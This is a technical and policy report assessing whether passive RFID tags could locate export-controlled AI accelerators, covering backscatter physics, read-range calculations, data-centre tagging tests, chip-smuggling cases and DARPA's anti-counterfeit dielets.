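# Passive RFID tags for tracking AI chips: read range, removal and cloning

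## Passive RFID tags and the problem of locating AI chips

A passive RFID (radio-frequency identification) tag is a radio label without a battery. A nearby device called a reader sends out a radio signal, and the tag uses its energy to send back a stored number. Shops attach these tags to clothes, and railways bolt sturdier versions to freight cars. A simple tag costs cents, and one that works on metal costs a few dollars.

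AI accelerators, the processors (such as data-centre GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models, cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The United States restricts their export to China, but smugglers get them there anyway, and US officials have few direct ways to find out where a chip went after it left port. This report examines whether they could use passive RFID tags, which are cheap radio labels, to do so.

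For the most part, a passive RFID tag could not show where an AI chip is. The tag does not measure its own position, and its reply can be read only from metres away. A successful read shows that a tag with a certain number was close to a certain reader at a certain moment. Concluding from this that a chip is in Penang, for example, requires a reader in Penang, an operator who reports honestly, and a tag that nobody has copied or moved from its original chip. A smuggler has good reason to defeat whichever of these conditions is easiest to defeat. The tags look more useful where people mostly cooperate, such as for counting stock in a warehouse or helping an inspector find one server among thousands.

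### How a passive tag works

A tag consists of a very small microchip, an antenna and a backing that holds them together. A read goes like this:

1. The reader transmits a radio wave and varies its strength to send commands. Under EPC Gen2, the common standard for longer-range passive tags, the frequency lies between roughly 860 and 960 MHz, and the exact slice depends on the country.
2. The tag's antenna catches a little of the wave's energy. A circuit in the microchip converts it into the steady current that the rest of the microchip runs on.
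3. The reader stops sending commands but keeps the wave going. The microchip now switches the electrical load on its antenna back and forth, so that the antenna reflects the wave more strongly, then less strongly. Engineers call this backscatter. The pattern of reflections carries the tag's data, and the tag never generates a radio wave of its own.
4. The reader picks the faint, changing reflection out of its own far stronger signal and decodes it into bits.
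5. Software behind the reader looks the number up in a database.

If the energy in step 2 is too low, the tag does not reply. The reader then cannot tell whether the tag is too far away, is behind a sheet of metal, has been destroyed, or was never there. A missing reply ought to make a regulator suspicious, but it has many innocent explanations.

The number typically has 96 bits. Eight identify the format, 28 the organisation that issued the number, 24 the type of product and 36 the individual item, which leaves room for about 69 billion items of each type. Like a licence plate, the number only identifies the item. The buyer's name and the chip's declared location are stored in the database. The standard also doesn't require numbers to be unique. When many tags are in range, each replies in a randomly chosen time slot, and as Saetia, Dobkin and Durgin (2025) explain in *Radio Frequency Identification*,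 a history of the technology, this scheme works even for tags without unique numbers. Two tags with the same number can therefore answer the same reader without any fault in the system.

Some tags carry batteries. In a battery-assisted passive tag, the battery runs the microchip, but the tag still replies by reflecting the reader's wave. An active tag also has its own transmitter, which a reader can pick up from as far as hundreds of metres away. With a satellite receiver and a mobile-phone link added, it becomes a tracker that reports its own position. US authorities have used such trackers on AI chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that officials secretly placed location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade outlet, some were about the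 size of a smartphone, and they were usually hidden in the shipping packaging, though in one 2024 case they were inside the servers. A passive tag cannot report its own position, but it has no battery to run down and works whether or not the accelerator next to it has power.

How a reader communicates with a tag also depends on frequency and distance. Close to the reader's antenna, in the near field, the two can couple through a magnetic field, as the coils of a transformer do. Further out, in the far field, the tag works with a travelling radio wave. The boundary is roughly the wavelength divided by 2π. Contactless payment cards use 13.56 MHz, where the wavelength is about 22 metres and the boundary about 3.5 metres, so a card held against a terminal is deep in the near field. The magnetic field fades steeply with distance, and Saetia and colleagues describe the short range of these systems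 as deliberate, because it keeps people from accidentally paying for a stranger's purchase from across the room. At 915 MHz, the wavelength is about 33 centimetres and the boundary about 5 centimetres, so almost every warehouse read happens in the far field. A tag too small for a proper 915 MHz antenna can still work in the near field, but the reader has to be almost touching it.

Passive tags can locate freight cars on American railways because the cars can only go where the rails go. The country has about 1.7 million freight cars and 140,000 route miles of track, and passive tags came into wide use on the cars by the early 1990s. Saetia and colleagues note that with readers at well-chosen points beside the track, each read gives an accurate location. The reader's position is known, and the car cannot go around it. But exported chips travel by air, sea and road through several countries,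 and the people moving them can choose a route with no reader on it.

### Where on the hardware a tag could sit

The word "chip" can refer to several layers of hardware, and a tag on one layer does not necessarily stay with the others. The innermost layer is the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. One or more dies sit in a package, a housing that connects them to other hardware and, in an AI accelerator, usually also holds stacks of fast memory. The package goes on a circuit board, which may be a plug-in card or a larger module. Boards go into a server, which often holds eight accelerators, and servers go into a rack, a cabinet at least as tall as a person.

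A tag could in principle go on any of these. Racks and metal server cases have plenty of room for an antenna, and a worker with a handheld reader can get near them. But accelerators can be removed from a server, leaving a tag on its case behind. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 GPUs and card listings around 400. CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable, but the listings show that sellers offer loose cards as well as whole servers.

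Placing the tag closer to the chip ties it more securely to the item the law controls, but also makes it harder to read. A label on a board sits among metal heat sinks and power circuitry. A tag inside the chip package, or one built into the die, would be much harder to remove, but it has only a few centimetres or millimetres of space for an antenna.

Embedding tags would at least be simple to organise, because so few factories do the work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI accelerators need, and that there is no alternative at comparable scale. A rule that bound TSMC's packaging lines would cover most new AI chips, but not the millions already in use.

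### Export controls and the supply chain

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department put export controls on certain advanced chips, and in October 2023 it tightened them. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The government lifted that restriction in July. On 8 December 2025, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales to China of the more powerful H200. An Nvidia chip in a Shanghai data centre may therefore be there lawfully or not, depending on its model and when it was shipped, so even a perfect location reading would have to be checked against records of both.

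The way companies sell AI chips makes them hard to track. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), described a chip passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user. Each sale is a chance to divert a controlled chip, which means moving it to an unauthorised user or country. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American investigators have less reach. Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale.

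In the biggest alleged cases, the suspects held the chips legally at the start. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 per chip. Even an expensive tag would add little to that price, so cost is not the obstacle to tagging chips.

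The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's survey of the company's sites accounted for the equivalent of about 86,000. Tags might have made that survey quicker, but the count would still have depended on the company letting inspectors in and on the tags remaining attached to the right machines.

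Smaller shipments follow similar routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, uses trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Customs warehouses along such routes are among the few places where an official with an RFID reader might come within range of a smuggled chip.

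Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also wrote that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. The statement contains no estimate of how many chips are involved.

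At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raised the further problem of remote access, mentioning reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Because those chips are where their owners say they are, no location method, including tags, would flag them.

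### The scale of smuggling

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure most likely comes from Epoch AI, whose central estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar figure, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's central estimate in H100-equivalents is about 660,000, perhaps a third of all AI computing power in China.

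Nobody has directly counted the AI chips diverted to China, so Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounts for allegations that may be false and chips that never arrived, and then scales up for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers reselling chips inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The dealer figures are rough, with ranges for 2024 of 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which are reasonably close, but they share some of the same press reports and so are not fully independent.

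Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. The diversion cases in its list add up to about 157,000 chips. If half of all smuggling is detected, the true total is about 314,000 chips, and if only a tenth is detected, it is nearly 1.6 million. Neither total is discounted for mistaken allegations. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not resemble chip smuggling.

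Trade statistics offer a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price per chip, the gap would be about 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone. Customs records can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but a six-figure total across all routes seems a safe estimate, and the exact number matters little for judging tags. A tag helps only if someone with a reader is already in the right place, and if the central estimates are roughly right, most smuggled chips passed through people whom no investigator was watching.

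### Published work on tags for AI chips

Very little of the literature on locating AI chips deals with passive RFID. The best-known early proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts methods by whether a chip reports its own position (as with GPS), compares nearby networks and radio signals with a map, or exchanges timed messages with servers in known places. It favours timed messages and does not include RFID tags in its categories. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues reviewed a wider set of methods, including inspections and inventory management tools. They judged inventory tools, which would presumably include RFID tags, not secure enough. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends on-site inspections, video inspections and timed messages.

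*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and mentions RFID only once, in a remark that timed messages resist spoofing better than GPS or RFID does. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Several of these proposals would track chip production or keep a registry of chip locations, but the tables have no entry for radio tags.

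Some phrases in this literature can be mistaken for references to RFID. Sastry and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that manufacturers could add a "physical unique identifier" to each AI chip during production. A news story about that work was headlined *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024). Such an identifier could be a radio tag, but it could also be an engraved code or a secret key in the silicon. A US official was just as vague in August 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported talk of "software or physical changes" to chips.

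As of December 2026, no one seems to have explicitly and publicly proposed putting passive RFID tags on AI accelerators, though the policy surveys may have missed a proposal in a patent or a vendor's brochure. No one seems to have published measurements of how well a tag can be read on or inside an accelerator, either.

One reason to consider passive tags anyway is that timed messages reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage, as Avellar notes. An accelerator in a crate has no power or network connection, but a passive tag works without either.

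The evidence therefore has to come from general RFID research and from tags built for other kinds of chip. The physics applies well to AI chips, since radio waves behave the same way around a server as around any other metal box. Experience from shops and railways is less relevant, because the owner of a freight car wants RFID readers to detect it, while the owner of an AI chip may not.

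## Read range and what limits it

The read range of a tag is the greatest distance at which a given reader can power it and decode its reply. It depends on the reader and the surroundings as well as the tag, though makers usually advertise a single number. *Antennas and Propagation in UHF RFID Systems* (Nikitin and Rao, 2008) relates the range to the power the reader sends towards the tag, the loss along the way, and the least power on which the tag can work. A label on a cardboard box in an empty yard might work 20 metres from a reader, while the same label on the lid of a server might fail at 1 metre.

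### The free-space formula

Free space means open air with nothing nearby that reflects or absorbs radio waves. There, a tag gets just enough power to work at the distance

r = (λ / 4π) · √(EIRP · G / P)

where:

- r is the range in metres.
- λ is the wavelength in metres, which is 0.328 at 915 MHz.
- EIRP (equivalent isotropic radiated power) is the reader's transmitter power in watts, multiplied by how strongly its antenna concentrates that power in one direction.
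- G is the gain of the tag's antenna, meaning how much it favours the reader's direction. A gain of 1 means that it favours no direction.
- P is the tag sensitivity in watts, the least power on which the tag's microchip works.

The formula follows from how a wave spreads. At distance r, the reader's power has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πr², and the tag's antenna collects the power falling on an effective area of Gλ²/4π. Setting the collected power equal to P and solving for r gives the formula. Nikitin and Rao's fuller version has two more factors under the root, one for how well the two antennas line up and one for how well the tag's antenna is matched to its microchip. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the short version gives the longest range the fuller one allows.

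In the United States, the federal rule as it stood in August 2026 (eCFR, *Operation within the bands 902-928 MHz*) allows a reader that hops among at least 50 channels to feed 1 watt into an antenna that concentrates it about fourfold, for an EIRP of 4 watts. An operator who uses a larger antenna must reduce the transmitter's power to keep the EIRP at 4 watts.

Makers state sensitivity in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which 0 dBm is a thousandth of a watt and every 10 steps down mean a tenth of the power. NXP's *UCODE 9xm* page lists a tag microchip with a sensitivity of −24 dBm, or about 4 millionths of a watt. With a tag antenna gain of 1, the range is

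r = (0.328 / 12.57) · √(4 / 0.00000398) ≈ 26 metres.

Somewhat more sensitive microchips are on sale. NXP's *UCODE X Boosts System Performance with Ultra-low Power Consumption and Standards-Based Features* lists a sensitivity of −26.2 dBm, for which the formula gives a range of 34 metres. Impinj (2024) lists −25.5 dBm for its M800 series, or up to −27.5 dBm when the reader uses a special power-up signal, and the formula gives 39 metres for the latter. Finished tags have a shorter range than the formula predicts. Zebra's *AD DogBone M830 RFID Inlay* lists a range of up to 22 metres for a label built on one of these Impinj microchips, compared with 31 metres from the formula.

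These ranges are much longer than they used to be. The typical tag in Nikitin and Rao's paper needed −12 dBm and had a free-space range of 27 feet (about 8 metres). Makers have since cut the power a tag needs by a factor of about 26, but the range has grown only about fivefold because it varies with the inverse square root of that power.

A tag's range grows only with the square root of the reader's power, which is the main reason nobody can stretch it to the size of a city. Doubling the range takes four times the power, and multiplying it by ten takes a hundred times. Impinj's M800 series shows the same relationship, with a privacy setting that makes the microchip 100 times less sensitive and shortens its range roughly tenfold. A reader would need an EIRP of about 5,900 watts to power the −24 dBm tag from 1 kilometre. From 100 kilometres it would need about 59 megawatts, some 15 million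 times the US limit. For a 4-watt reader to work at that distance, the tag would have to run on about a quarter of a trillionth of a watt.

A transmitter of about 6 kilowatts could produce an EIRP of 59 megawatts with a dish antenna about 13 metres across, which concentrates power around 10,000 times at this frequency. But the beam would be less than 2 degrees wide, so the operator would have to know roughly where the tag was to point it. The operator would also have to detect the tag's reply.

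### The return signal

The reader's wave weakens with the square of the distance on its way to the tag, and the reflection weakens with the square of the distance again on its way back. The reply that reaches the reader therefore falls with the fourth power of distance. In Nikitin and Rao's version for free space, the received power is

P_r = P_t · G_t² · G² · K · (λ / 4πr)⁴

where P_t is the transmitter's power, G_t is the gain of the reader's antenna, and K is the share of the signal that survives the tag's switching between its two states. In an ordinary tag K is about a quarter, because the tag spends part of its time absorbing power for its own use. At twice the distance the reply is 16 times weaker, and at ten times the distance it is 10,000 times weaker.

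Enigmatic Consulting's technical introduction *The RF in RFID* calculates that when a tag is 5 metres from a 1-watt reader, its reply reaches the reader at about a billionth of a watt. The reply weakens with the fourth power of distance, so at 26 metres it would be between one and two trillionths of a watt. The reader has to detect the reply while transmitting a full watt on nearly the same frequency, and some of that watt always leaks into its receiver. According to Nikitin and Rao, this leakage, rather than random noise in the electronics, mostly determines how weak a reply a reader can detect.

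The 2008 tag ran out of power before the reader lost its reply, so better microchips translated directly into longer range. But each improvement also makes the reply harder to detect. At the edge of its range, a current tag that runs on a twenty-sixth of the power starts its reply with a twenty-sixth as much, and the reply travels five times as far. The signal that reaches the reader is several hundred times weaker than the 2008 tag's was at the edge of its own range. This is presumably why Impinj has also changed the format of the reply, which it says gives an improvement of up to 7.5 dB, or a factor of about 5.6.

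At 100 kilometres, even if 59 megawatts of EIRP powered the tag, an ordinary reader antenna would collect less than a billionth of a billionth of a watt from its reply, well below the random electrical noise in any normal receiver. The 13-metre dish would collect more, but its operator would have to detect the reply next to a 6-kilowatt transmitter.

### What shortens range in practice

Metal is the largest problem for tags on computers. A metal surface reflects the reader's wave, and very close to the surface the reflected and incoming waves almost cancel, so a label lying flat on it collects little power. The metal also changes the impedance of the tag's antenna, which then no longer matches that of the microchip. If this mismatch wastes 99 percent of the collected power, a range of 26 metres shrinks to 2.6 metres.

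Metal further from the tag has a milder and less predictable effect. Nikitin and Rao put a tag 3 feet from a reader antenna in a small chamber lined to absorb reflections, then laid a metal plate 1 foot square on the floor halfway between them. The tag worked as before, but the plate changed the power the reader needed by 1 dB or more, equivalent to roughly a tenth of the range.

Reflections can also lengthen the range. Nikitin and Rao calculated that a reflection from the ground would extend their tag's range from 27 feet to 37 feet with both antennas 5 feet up, or to 48 feet with both at 6 feet. It would also create dead zones closer in, where the direct and reflected waves cancel, so an inspector could detect a tag from nearly 15 metres away and lose it a few steps closer. Tunnels, pipes and ducts can carry the signal much further than open air does, so a single long read is weak evidence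 of a tag's range elsewhere.

Liquids absorb the signal, and Impinj describes products that contain liquids or metals as traditionally hard to read. A closed metal container can block reads completely. Range scales with the square root of the power that reaches the tag, so a partial shield that lets through a hundredth of the reader's power cuts the range to a tenth. Server cases have vents and seams that let some signal out, but the amount depends on the case and the tag's position, so it would have to be measured.

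A tag's orientation affects its read range because most tags respond to waves that vibrate in one direction. Many readers send a rotating wave so that they can read tags at any angle, but such a tag can use only half of that wave's power, which cuts the range to 70 percent, from 26 metres to 18. A reader whose wave vibrates in one direction avoids this loss when the tag is aligned with the wave, but a tag at right angles to it may receive almost no power.

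Having many tags in range mainly slows reading. Tags reply in randomly chosen time slots, and when two pick the same slot, their replies collide. *Circuits … and then Cryptography*, a conference tutorial (Degnan, 2026), shows how the reader can then change the number of slots and have the tags pick again. Each round is most efficient with about as many slots as tags. With n tags and n slots, the expected number of slots holding exactly one tag is n(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 37 percent of n. For a pallet with 64 tagged accelerators, the first round would yield around 24 replies without collisions, and later rounds would pick up the rest. The delay hardly matters in a stockroom, but a lorry driving past a reader may be out of range before all its tags are read.

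Tags packed closely can also shorten each other's range, since each antenna disturbs the field around its neighbours. Nikitin and Rao list this among the kinds of interference that can severely reduce range. *Long-Range Backscatter*, a survey by Schepens, Callebaut and Van der Perre (2026), describes metal shelving in warehouses as a major barrier that forces operators to plan carefully and install more equipment.

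### Measurements on servers

The published evidence on servers comes mostly from companies that make or install tags, so it is probably biased in the tags' favour, but the distances are still short. Metalcraft's *RFID Server Rack Tags* sheet gives 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) for a tag that folds outwards to hold its antenna clear of the metal. Security Informed, a trade publication, gives 5 to 11 feet (1.5 to 3.4 metres) for Xerafy's Data Trak II, a 1.5-inch tag that works on and off metal. Both figures are around a tenth of what the formula predicts for a good label in open air.

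A small mistake in fitting a tag can make it unreadable. The University of Vermont's *Best practices RFID tagging* requires staff to fold server tags so that the antenna is enclosed within the tag. A tag stuck on flat and open will not scan.

The most systematic tests came from ODIN technologies, a company that installed RFID systems. RFID Journal's *RFID Benchmark Tests Prove Positive for IT Asset Tracking* reports that ODIN compared seven tags designed for metal, using two handheld readers and one fixed reader, on servers, racks, blades (thin servers that slide into a shared case), routers and PCs. Results were fairly consistent across types of equipment. Tag size was one of the biggest variables, and blades had very little room for a tag. RFID Solutions Online (2008) reported that a rack of 40 servers was inventoried in 12 seconds during the tests.

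ODIN also tried tags in a customer's working data centre with more than 500 devices. According to RFID Journal, ODIN's staff attached the tags to rack servers, blade servers and memory cards, then tested which distance worked best for a handheld reader and whether the angle mattered. Of these, the memory cards are the most like an accelerator card, although a modern accelerator has a much larger metal heat sink.

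These results are impressive for stocktaking, and tags have improved a lot since 2008. But the hard part of finding a chip is getting within a few metres of it, and a worker with permission to scan the racks from the aisle has already done that.

Engineers who wanted continuous coverage moved the antennas closer to the tags instead of extending the read range. *HP Taps RFID For Tracking IT Resources*, a news story, reports that interference inside server racks had made RFID impractical there, and that HP's laboratory built a custom reader to overcome it. In a model data centre run by T-Systems and Intel, each of four racks had its own antenna, wired to a shared reader, which identified a server when staff slid it into a slot. RFID Journal's *T-Systems, Intel Test RFID to Track Servers at Model Data Center* adds that another reader at the door logged equipment entering and leaving the room.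 This design works well if the data centre's owner wants it, but a smuggler would not install it.

### Tags with batteries, amplifiers or larger antennas

Better tags would not remove the limit. A battery-assisted tag does not need the reader's wave for power, but as Nikitin and Rao explain, its range then depends on whether the reader can detect its reply. The strength of that reply at the reader falls with the fourth power of distance. If a battery-assisted tag worked at 100 metres with a 4-watt reader, reaching 100 kilometres with the same antennas would take a trillion times the power, or 4 trillion watts.

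Adding a battery also loses the main advantages of a passive tag. HARTING's *How RFID Shifts Data Center Asset Tracking Into High Gear* (2019) advises data centres against battery-powered active tags because they add heat and weight to the rack and need replacing more often. HARTING has a commercial interest in this advice, but the point about replacement is hard to dispute, because an accelerator may stay in use for years and its holder would have to let someone change the battery.

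Another approach is to amplify the tag's reply. At a very low voltage, a tunnel diode can make a reflection stronger than the wave that caused it. Schepens and colleagues report that amplifiers built this way boost the signal by a factor of 10 to 10,000 while using 30 to 150 millionths of a watt. An ordinary tag runs on about 4 millionths. By the range formula, a 4-watt reader can deliver 30 millionths of a watt only out to about 10 metres, so beyond that an amplified tag needs a battery or another energy source. Tunnel diodes are also hard to buy, which Saetia and colleagues consider the main obstacle to using them in products.

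Light is one possible power source. *RadioGami* (2025) describes paper sensors that combine tunnel diodes with photodiodes, which turn light into electricity. The researchers put a sensor at one end of a 50-metre hallway and moved a receiving antenna away in 5-metre steps until the signal was less than 5 dB above the noise. Sensors with more photodiodes had a longer range, as the table below shows. Photodiodes would not help inside a sealed crate or a closed server case.

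The transmitter and receiver can also be in different places. A transmitter close to the tag gives it plenty of power, and a sensitive receiver can then be much further away, where less of the transmitter's signal leaks into it. Schepens and colleagues give the longest ranges for this arrangement, up to a kilometre between tag and receiver. But for a tag powered only by radio, the transmitter must be within about 10 metres, so somebody still has to get a device close to the hidden chip.

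| Source | Kind of tag | Range | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Ordinary label | Up to 22 m (maker's theoretical figure) | Only the reader's wave |
| Schepens and colleagues | Radio-powered, transmitter and receiver together | 1 to 20 m | A custom low-power microchip |
| Saetia and colleagues | Tunnel diode | 23 m | 29 millionths of a watt |
| Saetia and colleagues | Tunnel diode, later test | 1 km | Scarce components; the result was a detectable signal |
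| *RadioGami* | Light-powered tunnel diode | 27 m with 11 photodiodes, 46 m with 25 | Constant light |
| Schepens and colleagues | Solar-powered, transmitter and receiver together | 50 to 200 m | Light and a small solar panel |
| Schepens and colleagues | Radio-powered, transmitter and receiver apart | 500 m to 1 km from tag to receiver | A transmitter within 10 m of the tag |

The ranges from Schepens and colleagues are planning figures drawn from many systems, and the range at real sites is often shorter than the theoretical range. They cite one system with a theoretical range of 20 metres that reached 16.

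Larger tag antennas also extend read range. *Meta-Backscatter* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes tags made of many small repeating elements that concentrate the reflected signal, whereas common battery-free tags spread it in all directions and reach only a few metres. Concentrating the signal requires a tag that is large compared with the wavelength, which here is a third of a metre, so the tag could fit on a shipping container but hardly on an accelerator card.

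Regulation limits improvements to the reader. Saetia and colleagues describe groups of antennas that transmit in step, so that their waves add up at chosen spots, and these have read nearly every tag across large areas. But US rules for this band bar independent transmitters from coordinating, so such a system may need a licence for each site, and the concentrated power raises safety questions. Other researchers can detect a tag that has too little power to reply, because its microchip still distorts the incoming wave slightly. This could show that some tag is present but would not give its number, and without the number an accelerator's tag is hard to distinguish from tags on other goods, such as clothing.

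### Covering a city

A reader with a 26-metre range covers a circle of about 2,100 square metres. Singapore, where some of the alleged smuggling was based, has an area of about 735 square kilometres, so covering it would take roughly 350,000 readers, even if the island were flat and empty. Walls, upper floors and metal shelving would require many more, and the readers could not detect a chip once it had left for another country.

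Using mobile readers would reduce the number of devices needed, but they would still have to cover the same area. Schepens and colleagues cite a drone that, flying at 18 metres, could cover 2,400 square metres of farmland. Searching Singapore this way would require covering about 300,000 patches of that size. The chips would probably be under roofs and inside metal cases, and a smuggler could move them into a patch that the drone had already searched.

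Any wide search would also pick up many other tags. According to Saetia and colleagues, makers shipped 52.8 billion microchips for this kind of tag in 2024. Readers can limit replies to tags whose numbers fit a pattern, which would screen out most clothing tags, but they would still have to deliver enough power to the right tag.

Passive tags can therefore record that something passed a reader, such as one at a warehouse door, a port gate or the entrance to a server room. They leave no record between readers, and an investigator who has lost track of a chip cannot locate it by radio from across a city.

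## Tags built into a chip or its package

Data centres put tags a few centimetres long on the outside of server cases, where anyone with access can peel them off. Moving the tag inside the accelerator's package prevents this, but the smaller antenna can cut the read range from metres to centimetres or less.

There are three ways to put a tag on a chip:

- A surface label is a finished tag on the outside of the package. Anyone who has the chip can glue one on, so this is the only design that works for chips already in use.
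- An in-package tag is a tiny separate piece of silicon that the packaging plant places inside the housing. It has no wires to the chip beside it.
- An on-die tag is a set of tag circuits in the chip's own design. The factory makes them together with the rest of the die, with no extra assembly step.

Engineers have built in-package tags and circuits suitable for on-die tags, but their aim was to catch counterfeit chips, not to find smuggled ones.

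### DARPA's SHIELD programme

The largest effort came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In 2014 it launched SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense), a programme to keep counterfeit chips out of military equipment. Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* puts the programme's budget at $50 million over four years and cites a military estimate that up to 15 percent of spare and replacement parts were counterfeit.

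DARPA wanted a test that a buyer could run on the part itself, whatever its history, because records of who had held each part were not enough. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman) gives the example of a component for the Joint Strike Fighter, a US combat aircraft, that changes hands 15 times before final installation.

DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) lists the frauds that the agency wanted to stop, including used parts sold as new, factory rejects, unlicensed extra production, false quality markings and clones. These categories don't cover an ordinary smuggled AI accelerator, which is a genuine chip from the original factory and would pass a SHIELD check in either Shanghai or Texas.

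The buyer's incentives are different too. A company that builds missiles wants to know if a part is fake, so it will scan the part and set it aside if the tag doesn't reply. Someone who knowingly bought a smuggled accelerator has no reason to scan it.

DARPA's design was a square of silicon 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) on each side, which the agency called a dielet. In DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015), the goals were up to 100,000 transistors, a radio, encryption and tamper sensors, all on less than 50 microwatts (millionths of a watt) and for less than a cent. A check would go like this:

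1. An operator holds a pen-like probe, which plugs into a smartphone, within half a millimetre of the dielet. The probe's field powers the dielet.
2. The dielet sends its serial number, and the phone passes it to a server over the internet.
3. The server sends a challenge, which is a number for the dielet to encrypt.
4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and returns the answer, along with data from its tamper sensors.
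5. The server, which holds a copy of the key, checks the answer.

The secret key makes the dielet much harder to copy than an ordinary tag, which simply gives its number to any reader that asks.

The tamper sensors need no power, so they can record an event even when no probe is nearby. DARPA wanted them to record attempts to image the dielet, unsolder the host chip or open its package. It also wanted the dielet to be fragile enough that nobody could remove it intact.

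One of these sensors came from Sandia, a US national laboratory. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) describes it as a thin film whose electrical resistance changes when it reaches 220°C. A chip can get that hot when a thief unsolders it, but also when a factory first solders it to a board. The server would therefore need a record of how many such events to expect, and the article suggests the sensor might be able to count them.

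According to Scientific American, the probe would also read the dielet's GPS location to check that the chip was where it should be. A dielet that could work out its own position would be very useful for tracking AI chips, but the article presumably means the position of the smartphone held by whoever is scanning. A GPS receiver needs far more than 50 microwatts and a much larger antenna, and neither DARPA's launch announcement nor its programme page mentions reading a GPS location.

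### The dielets that Northrop Grumman and SRI built

Two teams worked on the dielet, one under the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the other under SRI International, a research institute.

SRI's dielet, which TSMC made on its 28-nanometre process, was 100 micrometres square and 30 micrometres thick. *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, describes two antennas on the dielet itself, whereas an ordinary tag microchip needs an external one. The factory gave each dielet a 64-bit serial number and a 256-bit secret key while testing the wafer, the silicon disc on which many chips are made at once.

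SRI showed the dielet in a small well in the package of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Bernstein and colleagues report that a complete check took one to two seconds, including internet delay.

Northrop Grumman's dielet was the same width but thinner, at 20 micrometres, according to Chorosinski, an engineer at the company. *5.8 GHz Near Field Power Harvesting Circuitry Implemented in 14 nm CMOS* (Suko, Ralston and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations and measurements of the dielet's main analogue circuits, including those that collect power and send the reply. A dielet could cost a cent because it is so small that a single 300-millimetre wafer would yield about 3.5 million of them.

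Neither team's public summaries give a measured reading distance. The half a millimetre reported in Scientific American is what DARPA planned. Serge Leef, who later ran the programme, also suggested a short range, saying in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that the operator touches the dielet with the wand or comes close to it.

The read range is short because the dielet is small. At 5.8 GHz the wavelength is about 5 centimetres, roughly 500 times the dielet's width, so the dielet's antenna receives travelling waves poorly and has to work in the near field. Once the distance is larger than the coils in the probe and the dielet, the magnetic field falls with the cube of distance, and the power the dielet can collect falls with the sixth power of distance. Doubling the range then takes 64 times the probe power, compared with four times for a tag in the far field.

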